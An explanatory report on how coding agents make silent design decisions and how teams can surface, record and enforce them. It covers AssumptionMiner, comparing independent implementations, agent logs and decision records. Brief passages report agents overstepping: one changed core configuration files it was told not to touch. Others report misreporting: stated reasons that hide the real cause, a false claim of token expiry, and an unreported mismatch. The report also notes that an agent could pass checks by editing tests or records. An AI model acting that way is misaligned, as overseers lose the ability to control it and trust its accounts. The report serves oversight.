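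Spec Kit's ranking by impact and uncertainty resembles *pL*, and both depend on estimates that may be poor. An error in *p* matters most for medium-sized decisions. For the date format, the agent does best to stay silent if *p* is 10%, record its choice if *p* is 30%, and ask if *p* is 60%. For the link, asking is best whenever *p* is above about 0.2%, so the agent does not need a precise estimate. It only has to recognise that the choice could be wrong, which is difficult if every program it considers uses an open link.

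Underestimating *L* can be much worse. If the agent thinks the link matters only as much as the date format, it will write a record, and the true expected cost will be 3,032. The loss often depends on facts that the project's files do not contain, such as contract terms or the number of customers. Agents' indifference to potential damage in UnderSpecBench also suggests that they cannot yet estimate the loss reliably on their own.

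A team can reduce this problem by listing subjects that the agent must always ask about. For the shop, these might be access to personal data, permanent deletion and payments. The list replaces the agent's estimate of *L* with the judgement of people who know the business. It would also override Spec Kit's instruction not to ask about retention, at least for features that store customers' data.

When nobody is available to answer, the best guess is the one with the lowest expected loss, which may differ from the one the approver most probably wants. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the product manager wants an open link, which customers can forward to their accountants, and a 30% chance that she wants a protected one. If wrongly choosing an open link causes a loss of 20,000, and wrongly choosing a protected link causes a loss of only 50 in complaints and repairs, the expected losses are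 0.3 × 20,000 = 6,000 for the open link and 0.7 × 50 = 35 for the protected one. The agent should build the protected link, even though the product manager probably wants an open one, and mention the choice in its summary.

### Decisions that appear during coding

Early questions uncover many missing requirements, but not all. Li and colleagues examined the original conversations between clients and freelancers to find out when new requirements came up. When the first request left out requirements, an average of 69.2% of the missing ones came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The timestamps do not show when the freelancers began to write code, so some of the later requirements may still have come up before then.

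People also find out what they want by seeing something work. The practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed kept refining their intentions during implementation, and some built a prototype first because they had only a vague idea. A product manager may have no opinion on whether cancelled orders belong in an export until she opens the file and sees them. If the agent asked her earlier, she would answer, but perhaps not as she would after seeing the file.

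Other questions arise only after the agent has made some progress. For example, the agent may need to ask how long to keep export files only after it discovers that the hosting service cuts off long downloads. If the product manager chooses one day, the agent may later discover that the nightly backups keep copies for longer. Because each discovery depends on an earlier choice or on a fact about the system, a list of questions covering every possible path would be far too long to answer.

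Asking after the agent has explored the project, but before it writes code, would catch some of these decisions. By then, the agent has seen that the invoice feature uses open links and can ask whether to follow that approach. It has not yet run the export with 200,000 orders, so it may not have discovered the problem with long downloads.

The agent can also pause to ask questions while it is coding, but work may then stop until somebody replies. An agent that gets stuck at midnight could lose eight hours over a question that takes two minutes to answer. Li and colleagues required all questions to come first because clients may not be available throughout a long project. While it waits for a reply, an agent can sometimes work on another part of the feature, or build the safer option and replace it later.

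A standing rule can also tell the agent when to stop and ask. Under the rule "Ask before storing customer data in a new place", the agent would ask before storing the export files, although nobody foresaw that decision when the product manager approved the specification. But the rule works only if the agent recognises that a temporary file counts as a new place. Otherwise the agent writes the decision into the code without asking, and the team can find it only afterwards, for instance by having a tool list the assumptions in the finished program.

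## Recovering decisions from finished code

A choice the agent never raised still affects how the program behaves, so a team can look for it in the code. Wu's tool, AssumptionMiner, gives a language model the original prompt and the finished program and asks for every choice the prompt did not require. A team can also compare versions of the same feature built by several agents, or search the original agent's log.

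### How AssumptionMiner works

Wu's main example is a prompt for a login system that "checks credentials and returns a session token". A typical answer has fewer than a dozen lines of code and contains at least five choices the prompt left open. Wu sorts these choices into six categories and reports how many of 180 test tasks contain each category.

| Category | What it covers | Choice in the login program | Tasks with at least one |
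|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | What the program assumes about its input | None listed | 86% |
| Data format | The form of the results | Session tokens are plain random strings with no signature or expiry | 75% |
| Error policy | How the program signals a failure | It raises a bare exception after three failed attempts | 81% |
| Persistence | Where and how the program stores data | Sessions exist only in memory | 4% |
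| Performance | Algorithms, caches and data structures | It searches the entries one by one | 76% |
| Security | Access, encryption and limits on attempts | It hashes passwords with MD5 | 3% |

AssumptionMiner handles each program in four steps:

1. The model reads the prompt and the code, lists every design decision that the prompt does not require, and names a realistic alternative for each.
2. It turns each decision into a record with a category, a description, a reason, the alternatives, a confidence score and a severity.
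3. A separate program links the record to lines of code. It looks for words from the record in the kinds of statement where that category usually appears, such as exception handlers for error policy.
4. A developer accepts, rejects or edits each record. If the developer replaces MD5 with bcrypt, the model rewrites only the linked lines, using the five lines above and below them as context.

The paper describes the model producing the list together with the code, but the published procedure starts from existing code. In principle, a team can therefore use the procedure on code from any agent. However, the reason in each record is a guess, because the model that writes the record may not have written the code.

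The categories only partly fit the shop's order export. An open download link belongs under security, and a file that stays on the server belongs under persistence, but no category covers the choice of a package or its version.

### How many decisions it finds

Wu's benchmark consists of 180 short Python tasks with 676 reference assumptions, or 3.8 per task. Three measures compare the tool's records with that reference list:

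precision = correct records ÷ all records the tool listed

recall = correct records ÷ all decisions in the reference list

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the shop's export contains five silent decisions and the tool lists four records, three of them correct. Precision is 75%, recall is 60%, and F1 is 0.67.

Wu uses two rules for what counts as correct. The lenient rule requires only the right category, so a record about one error policy can match a reference decision about a different one. The strict rule also requires the two descriptions to be similar in meaning, according to an automatic measure. That measure agreed with human judgement on only 24 of 30 sample pairs.

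| Method | F1 for the right kind of decision | F1 for the actual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for known code patterns | 0.081 | 0.019 |
| Reading the comments in the code | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| The previous two models combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.806 |

GPT-4o also wrote the reference list, so its scores are probably too high. The best independent result is an F1 of 0.816, which a program could roughly match without reading the code. Four of the categories each appear in at least three quarters of the tasks. A program that always listed one decision from each of those four would make 720 guesses, and about 572 would count as correct under the lenient rule, giving an F1 of about 0.82.

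The strict score of 0.662 is therefore a better guide. At that score, the combined models named roughly two thirds of the reference decisions, and roughly a third of their records matched no reference decision. The combined method also keeps only one record per category for each program. In the exercise about finding two numbers with a given sum, stopping at the first pair and returning an empty list both count as error policy, so the method can report only one of them.

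The functions in the benchmark average about 11 lines, far less than an agent writes for an ordinary feature. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked 111 of the reference assumptions and removed two. They judged only the decisions that GPT-4o had listed, so a tool that finds a decision GPT-4o missed gets no credit and may lose precision. The tested models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

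Only 13 of the 676 assumptions concern persistence or security, where mistakes can do the most damage. When matches were counted by category alone, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found three of the five security decisions and listed four that were not in the reference. In Wu's example of such a false record, the model reported that tokens expire after an hour, although the code contained no expiry. A product manager who read this would believe the program had a protection it lacked. The models also missed decisions that leave few clues, such as the choice to keep all accounts in memory with the line `users = {}`.

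*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested a related skill, finding unneeded code, on larger projects. In agents' solutions to the tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, 11% of the code was unneeded on average, and 89% of the unneeded code changed the program's behaviour. When agents audited their own changes, they found 36% of the unneeded code, and 66% of what they flagged was unneeded (an F1 of about 0.47). Finding unneeded code and finding silent decisions both require a model to separate what somebody asked for from what the agent added. The tasks differ because a necessary line can also contain a silent decision.

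A model can also work backwards without a list of categories. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) has a model reconstruct the original problem from the finished code changes, then compare its reconstruction with the real request. For the shop's export, the reconstruction might include "anyone with the link can download the file", which is not in the specification. The framework uses such differences to correct faulty repairs, so a team looking for silent decisions would have to show the differences to a person instead.

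### Changing one decision

Wu tested whether AssumptionMiner links decisions to the right lines, using the 109 assumptions that remained after the human check. A link counted as correct if the lines it shared with the reference made up at least half of the lines covered by the two together. AssumptionMiner got 56.9% right and a plain keyword search got 60.6%, although AssumptionMiner's regions overlapped the reference slightly more on average. Having Qwen2.5-Coder-32B choose the lines raised the share to 64.2%. Linking is difficult partly because some decisions consist of missing code. For example, if a token has no expiry date, there is no line about expiry, so the best available link is to the line that creates the token.

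Wu then changed one decision in each of the 180 programs. Rewriting only the linked lines altered 24% of the text on average, compared with 31% when GPT-4o edited the whole program and 55% when it wrote the program again. But only 83% of the targeted revisions compiled, while all the programs produced by the other two methods did.

Most of the failures were cascading edits, in which one change breaks code that depended on the old decision. In the login program, for example, MD5 always turns the same password into the same string, so the program can check a login by hashing the password again and comparing the strings. Bcrypt adds a new random salt each time, so hashing the same password again produces a different string. If the model changes the hashing line but not the comparison, every login fails.

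That program would still compile, and Wu did not test whether the revised programs worked, so the share of successful revisions may be well below 83%. For now, a team is probably better off giving the agent the whole program along with the corrected decision. The developer can still use the record to find what to correct.

### Comparing independent implementations

Agents that separately implement the same specification may settle its open points differently. A team can run the resulting programs on the same inputs and investigate every difference in output, without guessing in advance which points are open.

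Slides from a University of Texas at Austin course, *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, describe a small test of this method. Six agents, five running on Anthropic models and one on GPT-5.5, each built a rate limiter from the same short specification. A rate limiter restricts how often a client can use a service. In this one, each client has a balance of tokens that refills over time, and each request spends some. The specification did not cover requests that spend zero tokens, a negative number of tokens, or more tokens than the maximum balance. All six programs then processed the same 22 events.

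| Request | What the six programs did | What the course's authors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 0 | All six allowed it | Reject it as invalid |
| Cost of −1 | Five allowed it, and four of these raised the balance above its limit | Reject it as invalid |
| Cost of 10 with a limit of 5 | Five told the client when to try again | Tell the client that it can never succeed |

The programs handled the second and third requests differently, so comparing them would have alerted the team to both gaps. The comparison would not have revealed that anyone had made a choice about the first request, because the programs handled it the same way.

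When agents share defaults, their agreement is weak evidence that the specification settled a decision. If each of *n* agents independently picks the same one of two options with probability *q*, the chance that they all agree is *q*<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With six agents and *q* = 60%, this is only about 5%, so comparing their code will almost certainly reveal that the specification left the decision to them. With *q* = 95%, it is about 74%. If agents prefer open download links that strongly, all six will usually build exports with them, and the comparison will miss the decision.

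Agents also share mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers implemented the same specification for a missile-defence program. Ron and colleagues gave the specification to five agent systems running a range of models, and obtained 48 programs in three languages that passed 200 tests. They then ran all 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

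The program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. The most common mistake, made by many agents, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification, but their detailed analysis identifies a real ambiguity in only two of the 15 conditions, both about angles. The circle mistake looks more like a shared error than a decision the specification left open.

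Several programs can still be more reliable than one. Grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Voting removes mistakes that only one program in a group makes, but not those that most of the group share.

For the same reason, a majority cannot establish what a specification means. *Dixit inspired grounding of coding agents* proposes keeping a test if most, but not all, of the independent programs pass it. The idea is that agents who never communicate can agree only on the specification's natural meaning. But a test that required the rate limiter to accept a cost of −1 would be kept, because five of the six programs would pass it, and the team would then have a test that enforces the bug.

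Disagreement between programs doesn't prove that the specification has a gap either, because one of the programs may be wrong. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), the conflict rate among programs by Qwen-2.5-Coder was 16.89% when the requirements were clear and 21.52% when some words were ambiguous. On the same ambiguous tasks, the conflict rate between different models was 57.28%. A team will therefore probably find more gaps by comparing programs from different models than by running one model repeatedly, but someone has to check which conflicts come from bugs instead.

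A comparison also reveals differences only on the inputs that somebody tries. To compare the shop's exports properly, a tester would have to interrupt the database, open a link as a stranger, and check the server's disk the next day. A language model can help find such situations by reading the specification first. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models search the 5G mobile network standards for messages that the rules did not cover or allowed a program to handle in several ways. Experts accepted 185 of the 197 findings.

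Dang and colleagues then turned findings into tests for two independent, human-written programs. The programs behaved differently in 60 cases. For example, when a valid message referred to an outdated session, one program ended a single session, while the other disconnected the device entirely. The other 137 findings are not all cases where the programs agreed, because some of the protocols have no second implementation to test.

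The number of builds grows quickly for software that has to work in many settings. *All You Need is Specs?* (2026) considers a library that its maintainer publishes only as a specification, and asks whether every change to the text would have to be tested with four agents in 20 languages, for a total of 80 builds. The shop needs only one export, so a few extra builds are practical for a feature that handles personal data, but would be hard to justify for every new button.

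### What the agent's log contains

An agent's log may record a choice as the agent makes it. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) divides such a log into steps, each with a thought, an action and a result. In the export example, the thought might be that invoices already use open links, the action might be adding the same kind of link, and the result might be a passing test.

Claude Code and Codex save full transcripts of their sessions, but the *agent-log manual* describes the raw files as unreadable, with each line containing nested data. Claude Code also deletes its session logs after 30 days, according to Khairnar, who makes a tool for preserving them.

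Several developers have built tools that use a language model to search these logs. Webber's *Surfacing ambiguities and assumptions* describes a private tool called Spyder, in which a second agent reads the first agent's log and lists silent decisions, assumptions and departures from the instructions. Spyder gives evidence from the log, the likely impact and a suggested action for each finding, and the person's response influences later searches. Trajectory reads Claude Code's logs and labels each item as stated by the user, chosen by the user from several options, or inferred by the agent. Silent decisions are most likely to appear in the last group. Neither developer reports how many decisions the tool misses.

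The closest measurement comes from human conversations. *GADR* (2026) had an agent write decision records from transcripts of five software design meetings. The agent's 17 records covered about 18 of the 23 decisions senior engineers had identified, plus some they had missed. But it sometimes recorded a tentative idea as a settled decision, and it invented figures, including a count of more than 5,000 daily users. A coding agent's log also contains many ideas that the agent later drops, so a tool that extracts decisions from it should check each one against the final code.

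*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) examines the reasoning in 400 logs from four open-weight models. One task was to reserve certain tags in the forum software NodeBB for privileged users. The agent wrote: "Should system tags be case-sensitive? Probably exact." NodeBB converts every tag to lowercase before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED". The tests did not cover this case, but anyone reading the log could have questioned the guess.

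Finding that line is difficult because the average log contained 191 checkable claims about the task. At least 9.6% were false, but most of these did no harm. In the failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 was directly linked to a defect. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for hedged statements such as "Probably exact" and shortcuts such as "tests won't check".

The log can also omit the decision. In 61 of the 188 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim that explained a defect. Some of the defects came from edits the agent never discussed, and others from edits that contradicted its reasoning. Companies usually hide the raw reasoning of commercial models, so a team that uses one may see less than these researchers did.

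### Whether stated reasons match the real causes

A reason in the log can sound convincing without having influenced the choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it correctly describes how the model's computation led to its output. Suppose the agent copies the open link from the invoice feature but gives as its reason in the log that customers will want to forward files to their accountants. That reason is sensible, but the agent would have built an open link without it.

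Researchers have tested for this kind of mismatch by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, although their stated reasoning is more faithful than that of models without reasoning training. An existing feature in a project works much like a hint, so an agent may well follow it without mentioning it.

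*Project Ariadne* (2026) altered an agent's written reasoning. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that people do not cause climate change. Its final answer barely changed, so the written reasoning did not determine it. But ignoring a premise known to be false is sensible, and the case is therefore weak evidence about choices where both options are acceptable.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites more encouraging evidence from a study of three coding agents, in which the thought and the action disagreed in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps. This shows that agents usually do what they have just written, but not that they do it for the reason they give. Such rates can also depend on how they are measured. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), the measured mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold depending on how a program extracted the decision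 from the text.

Wang and colleagues tested causes more directly. They replayed failed runs to just before the agent submitted its work, then corrected one false claim they had linked to a defect. The agent fixed the defect in 162 of 182 cases, usually with a small edit. The researchers take this as confirmation that the claims caused the defects, but the evidence is weaker than that because the correction also gave the agent the fact it needed. An agent that had copied a faulty pattern without reasoning about it might have made the same repair after the same message.

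A model may also make a decision before the log records it. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of models working as coding agents. The classifiers predicted the outcome of future edits better than chance up to about 25 steps in advance. The models might have been planning those edits, in which case the log records some choices late, or their activity might have reflected only how difficult the task was.

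A team can record events instead of relying on the agent's stated reasons. *TraceCoder* (2026) describes a system that links each repaired piece of code to the test failure that led to the repair. This record covers only changes that follow a test failure, and a decision the specification left open may never cause one.

Changing one input and running the task again is a better way to find the cause of a choice. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) studied projects in which the instruction file contradicted the existing code. Claude Code's choices matched the code only 7.5% of the time, and Codex's 0.8%. Adding one sentence raised the shares to 94.4% and 88.3%. This comparison measures the sentence's effect without relying on the reasons the agents wrote down.

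The shop could run the export task ten times with the invoice feature unchanged and ten times with the invoice links protected. If the export links change along with the invoice links, the agent is copying the invoice feature. The product manager can reject an open link without knowing this, so twenty runs may be excessive for a single decision. But if the agent is copying the invoice feature, later agents are likely to copy it too, and the invoices themselves are still open to strangers.

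## Recording decisions and enforcing them

The agent that added the shop's order export might not have copied the invoice feature's open links if whoever built that feature had noted that they were a temporary shortcut. Writing such a note takes a few minutes, while recovering the decision from finished code is slow and often fails. A decision record is a short, dated note of a choice, its reason, its alternatives and its consequences. A team can also turn the recorded choice into a rule that later code must follow.

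### Why teams write decisions down

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that much of the knowledge about a program is in its developers' heads. Ghimire and Damian point out in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) that new colleagues acquire this knowledge over weeks by reading code and talking to people. A coding agent starts every session without this knowledge, so someone has to supply whatever the agent can't learn from the code.

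Early proposals for recording decisions were fairly elaborate. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) mentions a template by Tyree and Akerman for the rationale, assumptions and consequences of each decision, and a model by Jansen and Bosch that tracks how decisions depend on one another. Michael Nygard, a software developer and author, proposed a much lighter approach in a 2011 blog post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions*. He had noticed that newcomers who cannot learn the reasons for a puzzling decision have to blindly accept or change it.

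Agents can waste reviewers' time in the same way. According to tianpan.co (2026), teams that run several agents at once report seeing the same proposal in three separate pull requests in one week. The team may have rejected the idea months earlier, but only the people who were there know that.

Nygard's architecture decision record (ADR) has five fields. GDS, the British government's digital service, recommends the format and advises teams to keep records in version control.

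- Title: a name for the decision, as opposed to the problem.
- Status: whether the decision is proposed, accepted or superseded.
- Context: the facts that made a decision necessary.
- Decision: what the team will do.
- Consequences: what becomes easier or harder as a result.

Later templates, such as Markdown Architectural Decision Records (MADR), add the options the team considered. *Architecture Decision Record*, a guide on Martin Fowler's website, recommends one numbered file per decision. Once the team accepts a record, nobody edits it. If the team changes its mind, it writes a new record and links the old one to it.

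Few open-source projects keep decision records, according to research that Ghimire and Damian cite. They also cite a census of popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the directives to coding agents had no stated reason. An agent can follow such a directive but cannot tell when the directive no longer makes sense.

### A complete record for the export

Suppose the hosting service's time limit forces the program to store the export files. The agent asks the product manager how long to keep them and writes this record:

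```markdown
# 7. Delete order export files after 24 hours

Date: 12 November 2026
Status: accepted
Raised by: coding agent, before it wrote the storage code
Decided by: product manager
Applies to: CSV files that the order export creates

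## Context
The hosting service cuts off requests after 30 seconds, so the program
prepares exports in the background and stores them on the server. The
files list customers' purchases. The specification does not mention
storage. Nightly backups keep everything they copy for 30 days.

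## Options
A. Delete the file after the first download. This keeps the least data,
   but a customer whose connection drops has to start again.
B. Delete the file after 24 hours. Customers can try again for a day.
C. Delete the file after 30 days. Customers seldom have to request a
   second export, but a thief has longer to find the first one.

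## Decision
Option B. Many customers start an export in the evening and download it
the next morning. A job deletes expired files every 15 minutes. The
nightly backup leaves out the export folder.

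## Consequences
- A customer who returns after two days has to request a new file.
- If the server's disk fails, customers lose any waiting files.
- The shop has to monitor the deletion job.

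## Reopen if
- more than 5% of customers request the same export twice in a week;
- the export starts to include payment details; or
- the hosting service allows longer requests, so that the program no
  longer needs to store files.
```

The agent supplied the technical facts and the options, and the product manager chose. Her reason, that customers come back in the morning, is not recorded in the code. An agent that saw only the deletion job might shorten the retention period to an hour to save disk space, and every test of the three lines would still pass.

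Nygard's format has no field for when to reopen a decision. Such a field is useful because a later change elsewhere in the system can make a decision wrong. If somebody adds payment details to the export next year, 24 hours may be too long, and a record with this field gives that person a reason to ask whether to change it.

Few choices deserve this much text. Under the earlier cost model, the date format would deserve a line or two, and the file's name would not need to be recorded.

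### Who writes the record and who approves it

Several recent proposals adapt decision records to coding agents. GitLab's *Decision log* (2026) is a design for a list attached to each work item, GitLab's unit for planning tasks. In April 2026 the company described it as "still defining". Each entry has a description, an author, a date and a status of pending or decided. People can add pending decisions, and assigning one to a colleague puts it on that colleague's to-do list. Resolving a comment thread with "Make a decision" stores the result in the log. Agents can also write entries, and they read the log when they start planning.

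The pending status is useful because it makes an open question visible before anyone has an answer. But GitLab's list has no separate field for reasons or alternatives, so they are recorded only if someone puts them in the description. The design also does not specify whether an agent may mark its own entry as decided.

ADRs4AI, a toolkit by Jérémie Lumbroso, divides the work between agent and person more clearly. The agent writes a question with several options, a recommendation, its reasons, its confidence and a "falsifier", meaning evidence that would prove the recommendation wrong. A person then accepts the recommendation, overrides it or gives another answer. In one published record, the question is how a database of facts about AI models should handle corrections. GPT 5.6 Sol recommended keeping both the date when a fact was true and the date when somebody observed it, and Lumbroso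 approved this in one line from his phone.

A running log requires less work from everyone. *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding*, on Addy Osmani's website, suggests telling the agent to keep a file such as `fyi.md` up to date with what it did, how and why, and advises people to check it regularly. *The Missing Layer in Agent Code Review* proposes attaching a structured record to each diff, so that reviewers do not have to reconstruct the agent's intentions. Reviewers then see the record when they are deciding whether to approve the change, whereas someone has to remember to open a log in the project folder.

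Konrad and colleagues propose providing some of this information before any code exists, in an impact statement that lists what a request will add to the system. In their example, a request for structured data "adds validator, retry handler, fallback", along with about 330 lines of code and two new ways to fail. For the shop, the statement might list a background job, a folder of customer files and a job that deletes those files. A product manager who reads that list may well ask how long the system keeps the files.

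But an accurate impact statement is hard to write in advance. The figure of 330 lines comes from single runs of two of their chatbots. Konrad and colleagues also suggest a complexity threshold that triggers a review when the code exceeds an agreed size. The threshold is checked against the code actually written, but it would miss an open link that takes three lines.

| Proposal | Who writes | When | Who approves | Does work wait? |
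|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab's decision log | People and agents | During discussion and planning | Usually whoever resolves the thread or has the to-do item | The design has no such rule |
| ADRs4AI | The agent writes the question, a person the answer | When a question comes up | A person | Only if the team decides that it should |
| Running log | The agent | During the work | Nobody in advance | No |
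| Impact statement | Konrad and colleagues do not specify | Before the agent writes code | Whoever reviews the architecture | Yes, if the review comes first |

Aviation has a stricter rule. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must submit a requirement to the system safety assessment if it arises during development and does not trace back to a higher-level requirement. The shop could require a similar review for decisions about access, deletion and payments, and let work continue on everything else.

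The tests of stated reasoning suggest that an agent that writes its own record may give a reason that had no influence on its choice. How much this matters depends on the reader's purpose. A developer who wants to know why agents keep building open links needs the real cause. A product manager deciding whether to keep the 24-hour limit needs a good reason for it, and can judge the stated one on its merits, for example by checking when customers download their files. Records for this purpose should therefore contain facts that somebody can verify.

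It is harder to prevent people from approving decisions without reading them. ADRs4AI's phone app lets people accept a recommendation with one tap, and the record looks the same whether or not they studied the options. The website shows a screen with "Question 16 of 75", and at two minutes each, 75 questions would take two and a half hours. In *Yes to Autonomy and Control*, a developer describes clicking "yes" on nearly every command that needed approval. The developer's refusals came from noticing, outside any approval step, that the agent's reasoning had gone wrong.

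A team can ask the approver for more effort on high-stakes decisions. For the few about customers' data, she could write the reason in her own words, or the agent could withhold its recommendation until she has answered. Both would slow her down too much to be practical for 75 questions.

### When a recorded decision applies

Two accepted records can contradict each other. In *Why AI Architectural Governance Needs Precedence Semantics*, Theo Valmis describes a team where an engineer follows one decision and an automated reviewer follows another that overlaps with it. A person then approves code that contradicts a decision from the week before. Valmis has a stake in the problem, since *Architectural drift is the silent tax on AI-assisted development* presents his own product for enforcing recorded decisions, but the situation could easily arise at the shop.

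Suppose the shop later accepts record 12, a decision to keep files for accountants for seven days. An order export that a customer requests for her accountant falls under both records. One agent might delete it after one day and another after seven, and both could point to an accepted decision. The person who writes record 12 can avoid this by listing files for accountants as an exception in record 7 or by narrowing record 7's scope.

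Under the instructions in *Coding agents love decision records*, accepted records are binding, proposed ones are background, and superseded ones are history. If a task conflicts with an accepted record, the agent has to stop and discuss whether to change the task or the record. Unlike the guide on Fowler's site, these instructions let people edit accepted records, because Git keeps the old text. The agent then has a shorter file to read, but anyone who wants the history has to look it up in Git.

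The permission to object came from a project in which an agent working on a new feature preserved an outdated way of storing data because a record still described it as mandatory. The agent added another layer of code to make the new feature comply and did not report the mismatch. The shop could have the same problem with record 7. If the hosting service starts to allow longer requests, an agent may keep preparing every export in the background because the record describes that design.

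Inviting agents to update records caused a different problem in the same projects. The agents preserved every clarification, turned small implementation details into rules and made the text hard for people to read. According to an article summary on InfoQ's *Architecture Decision Records* page, ADRs also lose their focus when teams have nowhere else to put other important decisions.

In *Executable Architectural Intent*, Valmis separates knowledge that people and agents only need to find from a smaller part that must be binding. This sensibly answers the objection that there will be too many records. The shop can keep notes on dozens of choices in a searchable folder and put only a few, such as the limit on export files, in the rules that an agent loads for every task.

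### Instructions, checks and required approvals

Konrad and colleagues sketch three layers for connecting recorded decisions to an agent's work. Constraints specify in advance what the agent may do, usually through an instruction file. Conformance checks compare the code with the constraints. Knowledge, which includes decision records and maps of the project, gives the agent background. In their example, the constraint is "no new database dependencies without review", and a program checks the project's dependencies against it before the change spreads. They have not tested the framework.

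The following table applies the idea to three of the shop's decisions.

| Settled decision | Instruction to the agent | Automated check | Required approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export files last 24 hours | Keep no export file for longer than 24 hours | A test creates a file, moves the clock forward 25 hours, runs the deletion job and looks for the file | The product manager, for a new period |
| New packages need a review | Use existing packages, or propose a new one and stop | A program compares the lock file with a list of approved packages | An engineer, for each addition to the list |
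| New databases need a review | Store data in the existing PostgreSQL database | A program searches the code and settings for other databases | An engineer, and the product manager if the database holds customer data |

Instructions take the least effort of the three and often work. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a rule with a stated priority changed the agents' choices almost every time. But an agent can still ignore an instruction. In one case from *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, a user told an agent not to modify any existing code. The agent changed core configuration files anyway, and the system failed to start.

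*When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested whether models follow database rules given in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra wrote database commands in SQL for six updates, each involving a different rule. Each model wrote each update five times without the rules and five times with all six rules in the prompt. In four of the 60 trials with the rules, the SQL had no guard at all. If that rate held for ten independent updates, the chance that at least one lacked a guard would be 1 − (56/60)<sup>10</sup>, or about 50%.

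Some of the guarded SQL changed the data only if a condition was true, and otherwise changed nothing and reported no error. This enforced the rule, but the program that sent the command could treat a refused update as successful. For one rule, the SQL also grew from an average of 16 words to 153.

The paper therefore argues for putting such rules in the database, where they apply to every program that writes to it. If the shop keeps a table of export files, PostgreSQL can enforce part of record 7:

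```sql
alter table export_files
  alter column created_at set not null,
  alter column expires_at set not null,
  add constraint expires_within_a_day
    check (expires_at <= created_at + interval '24 hours');
```

An agent that sets a file to expire after a month now gets an error. The first two changes are necessary because PostgreSQL lets a row with a missing date pass the check. But the constraint limits only the date in the table. The deletion job still has to remove the file, so the shop also needs the test with the clock.

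Automated checks should run where the agent cannot skip them. *GenAI-based development platform* (2026) describes a checklist that tells an agent to look for unused code, style problems, type errors and missing tests before each commit, and to stop if anything fails. The checks are programs, but the agent still has to remember to run them. If the server that merges the code runs the same checks, it can block failing code even when the agent forgets the checklist.

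An O'Reilly article by Valmis contrasts automated reviewers, which share blind spots, with ordinary programs, which apply a rule the same way every time. Such a program still misses anything nobody thought to check. For example, a check that searches a Python project's manifest for new database packages misses SQLite, because Python comes with a module for it. The check would have to search import statements as well.

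Required approvals cover changes that a program can detect but not judge. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS lists who is responsible for which files, and a project can block merging until one of those people has approved. For the shop it might contain:

```
/requirements.txt    @shop/engineers
/docs/decisions/     @shop/product
/tests/policy/       @shop/product
/.github/            @shop/engineers
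```

The first line covers new packages. The other three protect the decision records, the tests that enforce them and the approval rules. Without those three lines, an agent whose code fails the 24-hour test could pass by changing the test or the record. If Twist and Zhang's low count of new dependencies is right, package approvals would rarely interrupt anyone.

### How well written rules match the code

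Ghimire and Damian compared the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects with the projects' code. They checked 41,090 mentions of folders and files, and 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which other parts or use an outside library.

The folder descriptions were accurate. About 5% pointed to something that the researchers' program could not find, but many of these were examples or placeholders. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in README files, which are written mainly for people. Descriptions also kept up with changes fairly well. Of the 1,151 that became outdated when code was moved or deleted, developers or agents had removed or corrected 61%, mostly in the same commit as the code change. The median observation period was only 67 days per file, so the results are weak evidence about records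 that are several years old.

The rules were much less reliable. The researchers confirmed that the code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of these cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One rule banned the `encoding/json` package from a project's business code, which imported it 107 times both when the rule was written and at the end of the study. Another banned a library of interface components that the team was removing, and its imports fell from 132 to 74.

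Some of these rules describe the program a team wants rather than the one it has, so the agent finds a ban in its instructions and many violations in the code. Ghimire and Damian recommend that teams mark such a rule as a goal, list the current exceptions and state the direction of change. For the shop, the rule could read: "New download links require a login. Invoice links do not yet, and we are replacing them. Do not copy them."

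New violations were rare. They appeared in 5 of 1,728 commits with visible traces of an agent and in 9 of 5,752 other commits. The rate was 1.8 times as high in the agent commits, but with only 14 violations the difference could be due to chance.

In the same study, the researchers found 357 sentences that contained a dependency rule, but could turn only 176 of them into automatic checks. Some sentences named parts of the system that did not correspond to any folder. Rules about who may read data or how long to keep it could be even harder to check, because import statements contain no information about either.

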